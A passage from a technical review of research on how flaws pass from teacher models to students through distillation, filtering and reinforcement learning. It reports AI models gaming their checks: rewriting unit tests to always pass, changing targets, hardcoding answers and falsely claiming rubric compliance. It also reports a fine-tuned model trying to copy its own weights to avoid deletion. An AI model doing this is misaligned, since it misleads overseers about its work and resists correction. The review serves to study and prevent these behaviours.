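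Let $p_S^{(k)}$ be the student's distribution at step $k$ of training, $p_T$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the target distribution. Teacher hacking occurs when, as $k$ grows,

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(p_S^{(k)},p_T\big)\ \text{decreases while}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(p_S^{(k)},\rho\big)\ \text{increases}.$$

This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

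Teacher hacking occurred when the student made 50 training passes through a fixed set of teacher answers. The student's distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. One to three passes did not cause this. The problem disappeared when the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training. A mixture with 10% fresh student text was enough to keep the student's distance from the oracle from rising.

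Variety in the fixed data mattered too. The researchers kept the number of answers the same but used a fifth as many prompts, with five answers to each. The training loss and the distance from the teacher barely changed, yet the student ended up further from the oracle. Using fewer prompts had almost no effect in translation, possibly because that dataset had little variety to begin with. Enlarging the dataset by generating two or three answers to every prompt helped in all three tasks.

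Fresh data probably wouldn't remove a reward artifact, though. A teacher that opens 21% of its answers with a compliment will do so at the same rate in new answers. Suppose the oracle and the student both start at 2%. Fresh data would pull the student toward 21%, but its overall distance from the oracle could still shrink because it was improving in every other way. Tiapkin and colleagues measured only the overall distance, and their teacher had not gone through reward tuning. Its flaws came from being a modest model trained on limited data, so the experiment shows the danger of repeating a fixed dataset but not how a student handles a reward's systematic bias.

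### When the teacher scores the student's own writing

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, scored by the teacher, instead of on the teacher's answers. A common objective is the reverse KL divergence. For the text so far, $h$, and a next token $a$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_S}\big[\log\pi_T(a\mid h)\big]-H(\pi_S).$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing a reward of $\log\pi_T(a\mid h)$ plus a bonus for variety. The teacher therefore acts as a learned reward, which a student can hack.

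Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful run with one that failed badly. Both used mathematics problems for training and questions from AIME, an American competition, for testing.

| | Accuracy (%) | Cut off at the length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Successful run:* teacher (JustRL-1.5B) | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
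| Student before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Student after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| *Collapsed run:* teacher (Qwen3-4B) | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The student in the second run ended up writing overlong, repetitive answers, which its teacher almost never did. The researchers found the reason by having the teacher score answers the student wrote before training. Almost none of the highest-scoring tenth were correct, and overlong, repetitive answers were far more common among them than among the rest. A likely explanation is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared five times, a sixth is a good guess, even for a model that would never have started repeating itself.

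The training loss settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one, so it didn't reveal the problem. Reading the teacher's own answers wouldn't have revealed it either, because the flaw was in how the teacher scored text unlike its own.

Differences in earlier training can explain why this student collapsed even though Tiapkin and colleagues found that student-written text prevents teacher hacking. Their students had already trained on the oracle's answers, whereas the collapsed student was a base model without such training. When Cui and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version, the collapse never developed. The original student also recovered when they ignored every answer that reached the length limit, and its average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%.

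Reward tuning of the teacher can't explain the collapse. JustRL-1.5B and the teacher in a second successful run were both trained with reinforcement learning, each starting from the same weights as its student. The successful runs also made the student better at problems it could already sometimes solve, but the researchers found no new problems it could solve. On-policy distillation seems mainly to amplify what a student already does. A tic the student never writes may therefore be slow to transfer this way, while a rare one that the teacher scores highly could spread quickly.

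### Traces that identify the teacher

Ordinary imitation leaves traces that outsiders can detect. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the outputs of five larger models, then tried to match each student to its teacher. Comparing the overall similarity of student and teacher texts worked barely better than guessing. Choosing the teacher that assigned the highest probability to a student's text was also unreliable. Gemma, for example, assigned especially low probability to its own student's film-review summaries.

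Sentence structure worked better. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog barked" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart using the 50 most common four-label patterns. On the students' texts, it identified the right teacher roughly 50–70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. So the students had copied sentence patterns that carry over from one topic to another.

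These traces can survive a lot of further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve public models that other groups built from them. Ten of the twelve had gone through reward-based or self-play training without any new R1 text. The paper's method profiles each candidate teacher's sentence patterns and corrects for how similar the candidates are to one another. It identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on both mathematical and conversational prompts, and correctly found that the two original base models hadn't learned from R1. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier identified nine of the twelve on mathematical prompts but only one on conversational ones.

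A developer therefore can't count on later reward tuning to remove a copied style. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, but its reward may not have created the patterns, since pretraining data alone can lead two models to favor different sentence structures.

Coding agents copy how a teacher acts as well as how it writes. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on records of Claude's work. The student inherited the teacher's full set of actions but used them less evenly than the teacher did. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so by this measure, acting like the teacher had little connection with success.

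### Judges that favor their own students

Copied style becomes a bigger problem when a related model evaluates the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another on two standard benchmarks.

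For a pair of students, let $w_{\text{own}}$ be a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $w_{\text{other}}$ its win rate when the other student's teacher is. The preference leakage score is the average over the two students of

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}}+w_{\text{other}}}.$$

If each student wins 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score is 24%.

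| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The bias was large in two of the three pairings and close to zero in the third. It grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear safe level. It also appeared when the judges were other models from the teachers' families. With GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing was 8.9% on Mistral-7B.

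In tests on several model families, the smallest students produced the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this directly, that small models mainly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. This explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which a common habit affects the loss far more than a rare one.

Two other experiments do point to copied style. In one, students learned by DPO from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers rather than from the teacher's own writing, and the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. In the other, a separate model rewrote the students' answers to neutralize either style or format while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, neutralizing style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each change cut the score less, from 18.8% to about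 14.5%. Style and format seem to explain a good part of the bias, but not all.

When asked whether a text came from their own student, the judges did about as well as guessing, so their favoritism didn't depend on recognizing the student. A fine-tuned BERT classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the texts did carry traces of each student's style, which a judge can respond to without being able to identify.

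The leakage score can't show which of two disagreeing judges is right, so Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already labeled, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They took the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly chose the other answer. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it, which is in some tension with the rewriting experiment, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

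A judge's bias toward its own style can easily be mistaken for progress. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a student on a teacher's answers, then uses the same teacher to compare the new student with the earlier version. The new student is no more accurate or helpful, but it has picked up the teacher's style, which adds half a point to its score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins 62% of the comparisons. If the developer trains several students and keeps the one with the highest win rate, they will tend to keep the one that copied the style most closely.

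Adding a judge from another company helps only if the two judges have different biases. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a near-zero preference leakage score, which means they differed little in how they treated each other's students, but two judges that overvalue the same thing would also score near zero. All the commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers more often than people did. A student that copied a teacher's flattery could therefore win with every one of them while the preference leakage score stayed near zero.

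## Exploits that pass the filter and return under reward

Flattery reaches a student model because ordinary filters don't screen for it. An exploit such as a rewritten unit test gets through because it produces the result the filter selects for. If developers keep every solution that passes a test and discard the rest, without checking how each one passed, they keep solutions that cheated and lose honest attempts that failed.

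Filtering can make an exploit more common. Suppose a generator solves the task in 5% of attempts, cheats in 1% and fails without cheating in the other 94%. If the filter keeps every solution and every cheat but rejects the other failures, the share of cheats rises from 1% of the attempts to about 17% of the filtered data, before any student has trained on it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats correctness as relative to the checker for reasons like this. It recommends that anyone who calls a dataset correct also state the checker's version, the filtering rule and the known ways to fool the checker.

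### How false passes build up on hard problems

A filter also lets some ordinary mistakes through. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, work out how many of the passing answers are wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the generator solves a problem in one attempt, and $\epsilon$ the probability that a wrong answer passes. If every right answer passes, Bayes' rule gives

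$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 attempts with a fairly strict checker that passes 2% of wrong answers.

| Attempts solved | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

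Every row uses the same checker, and only the share of attempts that the generator solves changes. When that share falls below about 2%, most of what the filter keeps is wrong.

A false positive rate of 2% is realistic for some checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, gives that figure for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. But the model also rejected 39.2% of right answers, which would raise the share of wrong answers in the second row from 28% to 38%. A general language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, 29% of the kept answers would be wrong even if the generator got half its attempts right.

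The rate also depends on which generator produces the answers. According to the same review, some model judges accept a single symbol or a generic opening line in place of a solution. On such inputs, the false-positive rate averaged 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A generator tuned against one of these judges could learn to exploit the same weakness, so $\epsilon$ measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too low for its outputs.

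### Sampling until something passes

Developers often handle hard problems by sampling more answers until one passes. Rao and colleagues argue that this brings in answers that are especially likely to be false passes. If one answer in $N$ passes, the natural estimate of the pass rate is $1/N$, and the matching estimate of the solve rate is

$$\hat\alpha=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1/N-\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right).$$

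With $\epsilon$ at 2%, a pass has a 2% chance of being false if it first appears on the second attempt and a 31% chance if it first appears on the sixteenth. At the fiftieth, the estimated solve rate reaches zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that the pass is false, which is too much to conclude from one observation. The researchers also prove a version that averages over the plausible solve rates instead of picking one, and the expected share of false passes still rises with $N$.

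In a test on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers per problem, and a program compared each final answer with the reference answer. Three mathematics PhDs then reviewed 100 passing answers from each of three groups, without knowing which group an answer came from. They judged 28% of the passes false when the first two attempts had included one pass and one failure, 35% when the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. With samples of this size, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is hard to explain by chance.

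Most of these false passes probably have the right final answer, since the program had already matched it. Under the paper's instructions, model judges fail a correct answer if its reasoning has a serious gap, and the human reviewers seem to have used a similar standard. Many of the false passes are therefore likely lucky guesses or broken derivations rather than deliberate tricks. A student that imitates them would still learn to write arguments that don't support their conclusions.

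The rise is also gentler than the formula predicts. To get 28% in the easiest group, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 22%. On a problem with only one or two passes in eight attempts, that value would make at least 84% of the passes false, but the reviewers found 49% in the hardest group. This is probably because the answers to harder problems are harder to hit by accident. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a constant $\epsilon$ is a simplification.

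Another test replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0", so that only a wrong solution could match them. With 16 samples per problem, the model found a solution matching the false answer for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.3% for two samples. Still, the model trained on 16 samples per problem was more accurate than the one trained on two (19.1% versus 12.7%), so the extra false passes were not the main influence on accuracy.

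Their own method samples only two or three answers. If the first two fail, the model is shown the correct answer and rewrites one of them. The rewrite enters the data only if its reasoning leads to the correct answer when that answer is hidden. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method averaged 22.2% accuracy, compared with 20.7% for sampling 16 answers, and took about a fifth of the processing time. On Qwen3-4B, the two methods were about equal.

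### Unit tests as filters

Code gives a cleaner measurement because an online judge can establish whether a program is correct. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets of automatically generated tests for programming contest problems. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed TACO, an existing set of tests, 96% were correct on the easiest problems but only 18% on the hardest. For GPT-4o's programs on the same hardest problems, the figure was 63%. The tests were the same, so the difference comes from the programs, and GPT-4o's higher solve rate explains at least part of it. The paper's own tests, which include inputs designed to break slow or careless programs, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's figure on the hardest problems from 18% to 56%.

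A filter is therefore least reliable on the problems for which developers most need synthetic solutions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without any training. Cheating code that agents passed along as examples persisted mainly on hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce.

He and colleagues also tested how much filtering affects the student. They had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 4,989 problems five times, then fine-tuned three copies of it on its own solutions, using one solution per problem.

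| Training solutions | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Passed the tests | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| Chosen at random | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Failed the tests | 34.0 | 54.9 |

Solutions that passed made better training data than the others, although every trained copy got worse at solving problems in one attempt. Small differences between the copies are weak evidence, because the evaluation used only 105 problems and the copy trained on random solutions did worse on single attempts than the one trained only on failures.

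*Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Dropping the teacher's failed attempts made almost no difference on one set of tasks (56.0 against 56.4). On a harder set, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 while cutting the data by half, though that gain is about as large as the reported margins of error. Both experiments measure the benefit of removing failures that the checker detects, and these don't include exploits, which pass the check.

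### A few cheating solutions in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces an exploit from a teacher's outputs, through a filter, into several students, and then through reinforcement learning. The paper uses a small programming task based on the Countdown game, in which players combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank space for the expression, and a second file contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can cheat by changing either one.

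The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test reports success. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. An answer counts as cheating when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Because simple arithmetic determines the true reward, the researchers could calculate the cheating rate exactly, which is rarely possible in realistic coding tasks.

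The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It produced about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 with a proxy reward of 1. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were cheats. The filter failed to remove them, but it hardly raised the cheating rate because nearly every solution passed.

The filter did affect what the students saw when the teacher got stuck. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, for example by making the test always return "True". If it had admitted failure instead, the proxy reward would have been 0 and the filter would have dropped the answer. So every kept solution in which o4-mini never found a valid expression is a cheat.

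The students first trained on these solutions for five epochs. Their cheating rates were close to zero when reinforcement learning began, so an ordinary check after fine-tuning would probably have found nothing alarming. During reinforcement learning, the students trained on 4,000 new problems with the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. Several learned to cheat within 100 steps. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

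The odds formula helps explain the jump from 1.2% to 96.3%, which takes about eleven doublings of the odds. The reward steadily raises the odds of cheating because rewriting the test always works, while an honest attempt works only if the student finds a solution. The true reward fell as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat, so cheating replaced some solutions they could have found honestly.

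### Models that resisted

Reinforcement learning alone produced much less cheating. Of eight models that were not fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the game itself, even with the same imperfect reward.

Some models also resisted after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they didn't test it. Size alone can't be the reason, since Qwen3-8B is about as large as Llama-3.1-8B and did not resist.

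To test whether a larger share of cheats would overcome this resistance, the researchers built training sets of 2,000 solutions each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They trained three small models and kept the rest of the training the same. In all three, cheating appeared later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with every share. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%, while both reached 45–52% with the larger shares.

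The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the concentration of cheats matters more than their number. The model stayed below 20% after training on the full dataset, which had about 187 cheats, but reached 80% after training on the small one, which had 100. The two datasets also differ in how much honest practice they provide, which could be part of the reason.

A higher dose does not always lead to more cheating. Without fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-3B cheated in about 60% of its answers after reinforcement learning. With the 5% dose, it cheated in only 19%. Fine-tuning on a mostly honest dataset may have made it better at the game, leaving less to gain from cheating.

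How much a model cheats before reinforcement learning doesn't determine when cheating takes over during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes in their tests. They measured the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were cheats. Some models that cheated more at the start reached this point later. The learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems all affected the timing, and one order nearly doubled the time before cheating took over.

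The takeover step also varied by chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical takeover step in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was about 24%. Because the dose test keeps the recipe fixed, it is good evidence that a higher concentration of cheats speeds up cheating under that recipe. It doesn't establish a safe concentration for other recipes, and small differences between its curves could easily be noise.

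### The same trick as the teacher

The students seem to have learned a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been trained on o4-mini's solutions, changed the target instead of the test every time it cheated.

In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. The larger model left the expression empty and made the test accept anything. The smaller one computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

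The models in this comparison differ in size as well as in training. A fairer test would compare the tricks of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without the fine-tuning, since it cheats either way. Still, the match with the teacher is close, which is to be expected because imitation determines which tricks the student occasionally tries, and reinforcement learning then amplifies them.

The trained models cheated in another way on new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they typically cheated by writing the expected answers directly into the program. The researchers showed the models up to three of the tests, and a model judge then looked for cheating among the solutions that passed those tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. On a harder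 set of problems, the rates after training were 10–14%.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that training on one narrow game made the models worse at ordinary programming or more focused on the visible tests. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

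### Taking the cheats out

Removing the cheating solutions provides the strongest evidence that they caused the problem. The researchers took every cheat out of the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. Fewer than 200 of the more than 15,000 solutions were therefore enough to make a model that otherwise almost never cheats do so almost always. This filter requires calculating the true reward for every training example, which is easy in Countdown but may be impossible for open-ended work. It also removes only visible cheating, so it couldn't catch traits that pass through apparently unrelated data, like the preference for owls.

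One method for suppressing cheating during reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a real solution, $1-p$ for a cheat and 0 for a failure, with the penalty $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties kept cheating below 20% while the true reward continued to improve. Larger penalties worked better, possibly because a student that solves more than a fraction $1-p$ of its problems gets more reward by trying honestly than by cheating. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%.

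In this game, a model can cheat only by editing something it should have left alone. Comparing the files before and after is therefore enough to detect cheating, so the penalty doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Instructions not to cheat worked less well. They quickly reduced cheating, but the stricter version drove the true reward to zero and the milder one left it near 40%. Inoculation prompting tells the model about the loophole during training and removes the hint afterward. It nearly eliminated cheating in use but set back honest performance early in training.

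Countdown-Code supports most of the steps by which an exploit passes from generator to student, but not the first, because it doesn't establish why o4-mini cheated. Reward tuning is an obvious possible cause, but the prompt also told the model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed and asked it to return both files. Running an earlier checkpoint of o4-mini with the same prompt would help to separate these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show what happens with a learned reward, because its reward is a program.

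### Claiming to answer the question

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match with a model-based reward. Its tasks were open-ended science questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of satisfied items.

A larger teacher model had access to the rubric and tried to satisfy it. One group of students trained by supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's complete answers, without access to the rubric. Another group learned from the same teacher by on-policy distillation. Both groups then trained with reinforcement learning against the Qwen3-32B judge.

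After 600 steps, many answers from the first group claimed to satisfy the rubric instead of doing so. One question asked for a derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The answer stated that it was "at least 7000 words long", covered the full derivation and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, while an answer from the other group that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

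A search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the first group's answers and 1.7% of the second's. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that satisfied each item, the first group's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently detect the missing content, but its original instructions didn't require it to check.

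The second group's score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge rescored only the flagged answers. With 1.7% of answers flagged, the average could have fallen by at most 0.017, however many other tricks the remaining answers contained.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers included claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then amplified the claims because the judge rewarded them. The teacher's instructions were to maximize its score but not to mention the rubric. This explanation fits the Countdown-Code results well. To confirm it, the researchers would have to remove such claims from the teacher's answers and retrain the students.

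A second run makes the explanation less certain. The researchers dropped the instruction to maximize the score and asked the teacher only for complete answers. The students' new exploit was to outline what an answer should contain instead of giving one. One student's answer to why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation included the instruction to "provide a quantitative example" and received full marks. A rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The judge's weakness may therefore be enough to produce some exploit, and the teacher's style may influence which one.

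Choosing the teacher's answers by score didn't help much either. For a set of health questions, the researchers fine-tuned students on the four highest-scoring of eight teacher answers, the four lowest-scoring or a random four. Students trained on the highest-scoring answers did slightly better at first, but after 300 steps of reinforcement learning, they did about as well as those trained on the lowest-scoring answers. The researchers measured rubric scores in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether selection changed the amount of cheating.

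The collapse doesn't always follow supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's overall comparison on the science questions, a different judge, told to ignore empty claims, gave the 7-billion-parameter models 0.815 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 0.829 after distillation and reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation doesn't always prevent exploits either, since Cui and colleagues found that a student can exploit the teacher's probabilities.

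### From harmless tricks to wider misbehavior

In these experiments, the students mostly learned to cheat at tasks with an obvious score. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues asked whether imitating harmless cheating also changes a model's behavior elsewhere. They built a dataset of 1,073 short conversations covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing an email or a poem. In each, the user explains how they will score the answer, and the assistant produces poor work that scores well. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a model judge removed those with harmful or dishonest content.

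Four models fine-tuned on this data learned to exploit scoring rules they hadn't seen. They preferred graders who were likely to overlook bad work, and when asked to write their own reward function, they tended to write one that gave the maximum score. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also tried to hack a chess program in 94% of games instead of playing normally. When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 27% to 8%, which the researchers attribute to training on single-turn conversations.

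GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scoring. It sometimes gave dangerous advice, described plans for a dictatorship or tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion. Misaligned responses were generally less common than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but attempts to copy the weights were more common. This behavior appeared even though the filter had removed the obviously harmful examples, so screening a dataset for harmful content may not prevent harmful behavior if the cheating remains.

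Training GPT-4.1 on the full range of tasks produced the wider misbehavior, but training it only on the coding examples didn't. The solutions in Countdown-Code are all code from a single game, so this suggests they would be more likely to teach a model to cheat than to resist deletion. A general instruction dataset with cheats in many kinds of task might be riskier.

Taylor and colleagues found that both the cheating and the wider misbehavior persisted when they heavily diluted the examples with ordinary conversations. But their dataset is unusual because the user describes the flawed scoring rule in every example and the assistant exploits it openly. Cheats that a real filter misses would be rarer and harder to recognize, and a student might learn something narrower from them.

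## Transfer after the visible artifact is removed

Countdown-Code found that students stopped learning to cheat when every cheating solution was deleted from the training data. But a filter can remove every bad output and still leave traces of what produced them. Some traces are readable, such as a thought about cheating that comes before an honest answer. Others are statistical, spread over many small choices of words or numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

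### Honest answers from a prompt to cheat

In an experiment on the effect of readable traces, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems along with their tests. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating some input as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward if it failed them. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

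The researchers then sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones. A model judge did most of the sorting, and a manual check caught two or three cheating answers it had missed. The final dataset had just 146 examples, each an honest program preceded by the model's reasoning.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt made it cheat more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the prompt in the training examples, cheating fell. Training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the prompt left in. That last comparison makes the effect look stronger than it is, because a model trained on cheats alongside a prompt that asks for them may learn only to follow the prompt.

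The exploit probably passes through the reasoning in the training data. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. The filter checked the program and not the reasoning, so the idea of satisfying the faulty test stayed in the data.

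A hypothetical example shows why filtering out cheating answers changes the reasoning so little. Suppose the model reasons about satisfying the tests in 5% of its responses without the prompt and 50% with it. Suppose also that, with the prompt, it cheats in half of the responses that contain such reasoning and 6% of the others, or 28% overall. Removing every response that cheats lowers the share with such reasoning only from 50% to 35%, which is still seven times the rate without the prompt.

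A model trained on this data learns to think about the tests more often, but also to stay honest after doing so. If cheating happens only after such thoughts, its rate is how often they occur multiplied by how often they lead to cheating. For example, if the thoughts go from 5% of answers to 35%, and the share that lead to cheating falls from 50% to 25%, cheating rises from 2.5% to about 9%. A model that already thinks about the tests in most of its answers can't start doing so much more often, so training may make it more honest.

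The results on other models fit this account. Training on the same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

The researchers largely agree with the objection that the labels were perfect only for the final answers and that the models could learn to cheat from the visible reasoning. They chose the other base models to check whether a hidden signal fully explained the effect, and concluded that it didn't, although one may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. Training on the programs without the reasoning would separate the two influences, but they hadn't tried it. They also think this effect is almost certainly not why deployed models cheat today.

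The models trained on GPT-4o-mini's outputs were not told to cheat. Reward tuning could similarly lead a generator to include reasoning about its grader even in answers that end honestly, and a developer who checks only outcomes would keep those answers too.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Some traits transfer even when the training data contains no reasoning or words. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and asked it for its favorite animal.

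Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after researchers removed those with negative associations, such as 666. Teachers also passed on traits through code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

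Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed some references by asking language models to classify the data, putting samples of it into a model's prompt to see whether the trait appeared, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Changing the student's base model usually stopped the transfer. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. If the numbers carried a general meaning, such as a code for owls, the Qwen student should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, allows for base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

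### Why imitation moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the result. When teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

The main idea is easiest to see with squared error. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let $J(x)$ describe how the model's outputs on input $x$ respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)d$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ toward those outputs changes the student's weights by

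$$s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|J(x)d\|^2\big]\ge 0.$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It stays put only if $d$ has no effect on any output in the dataset.

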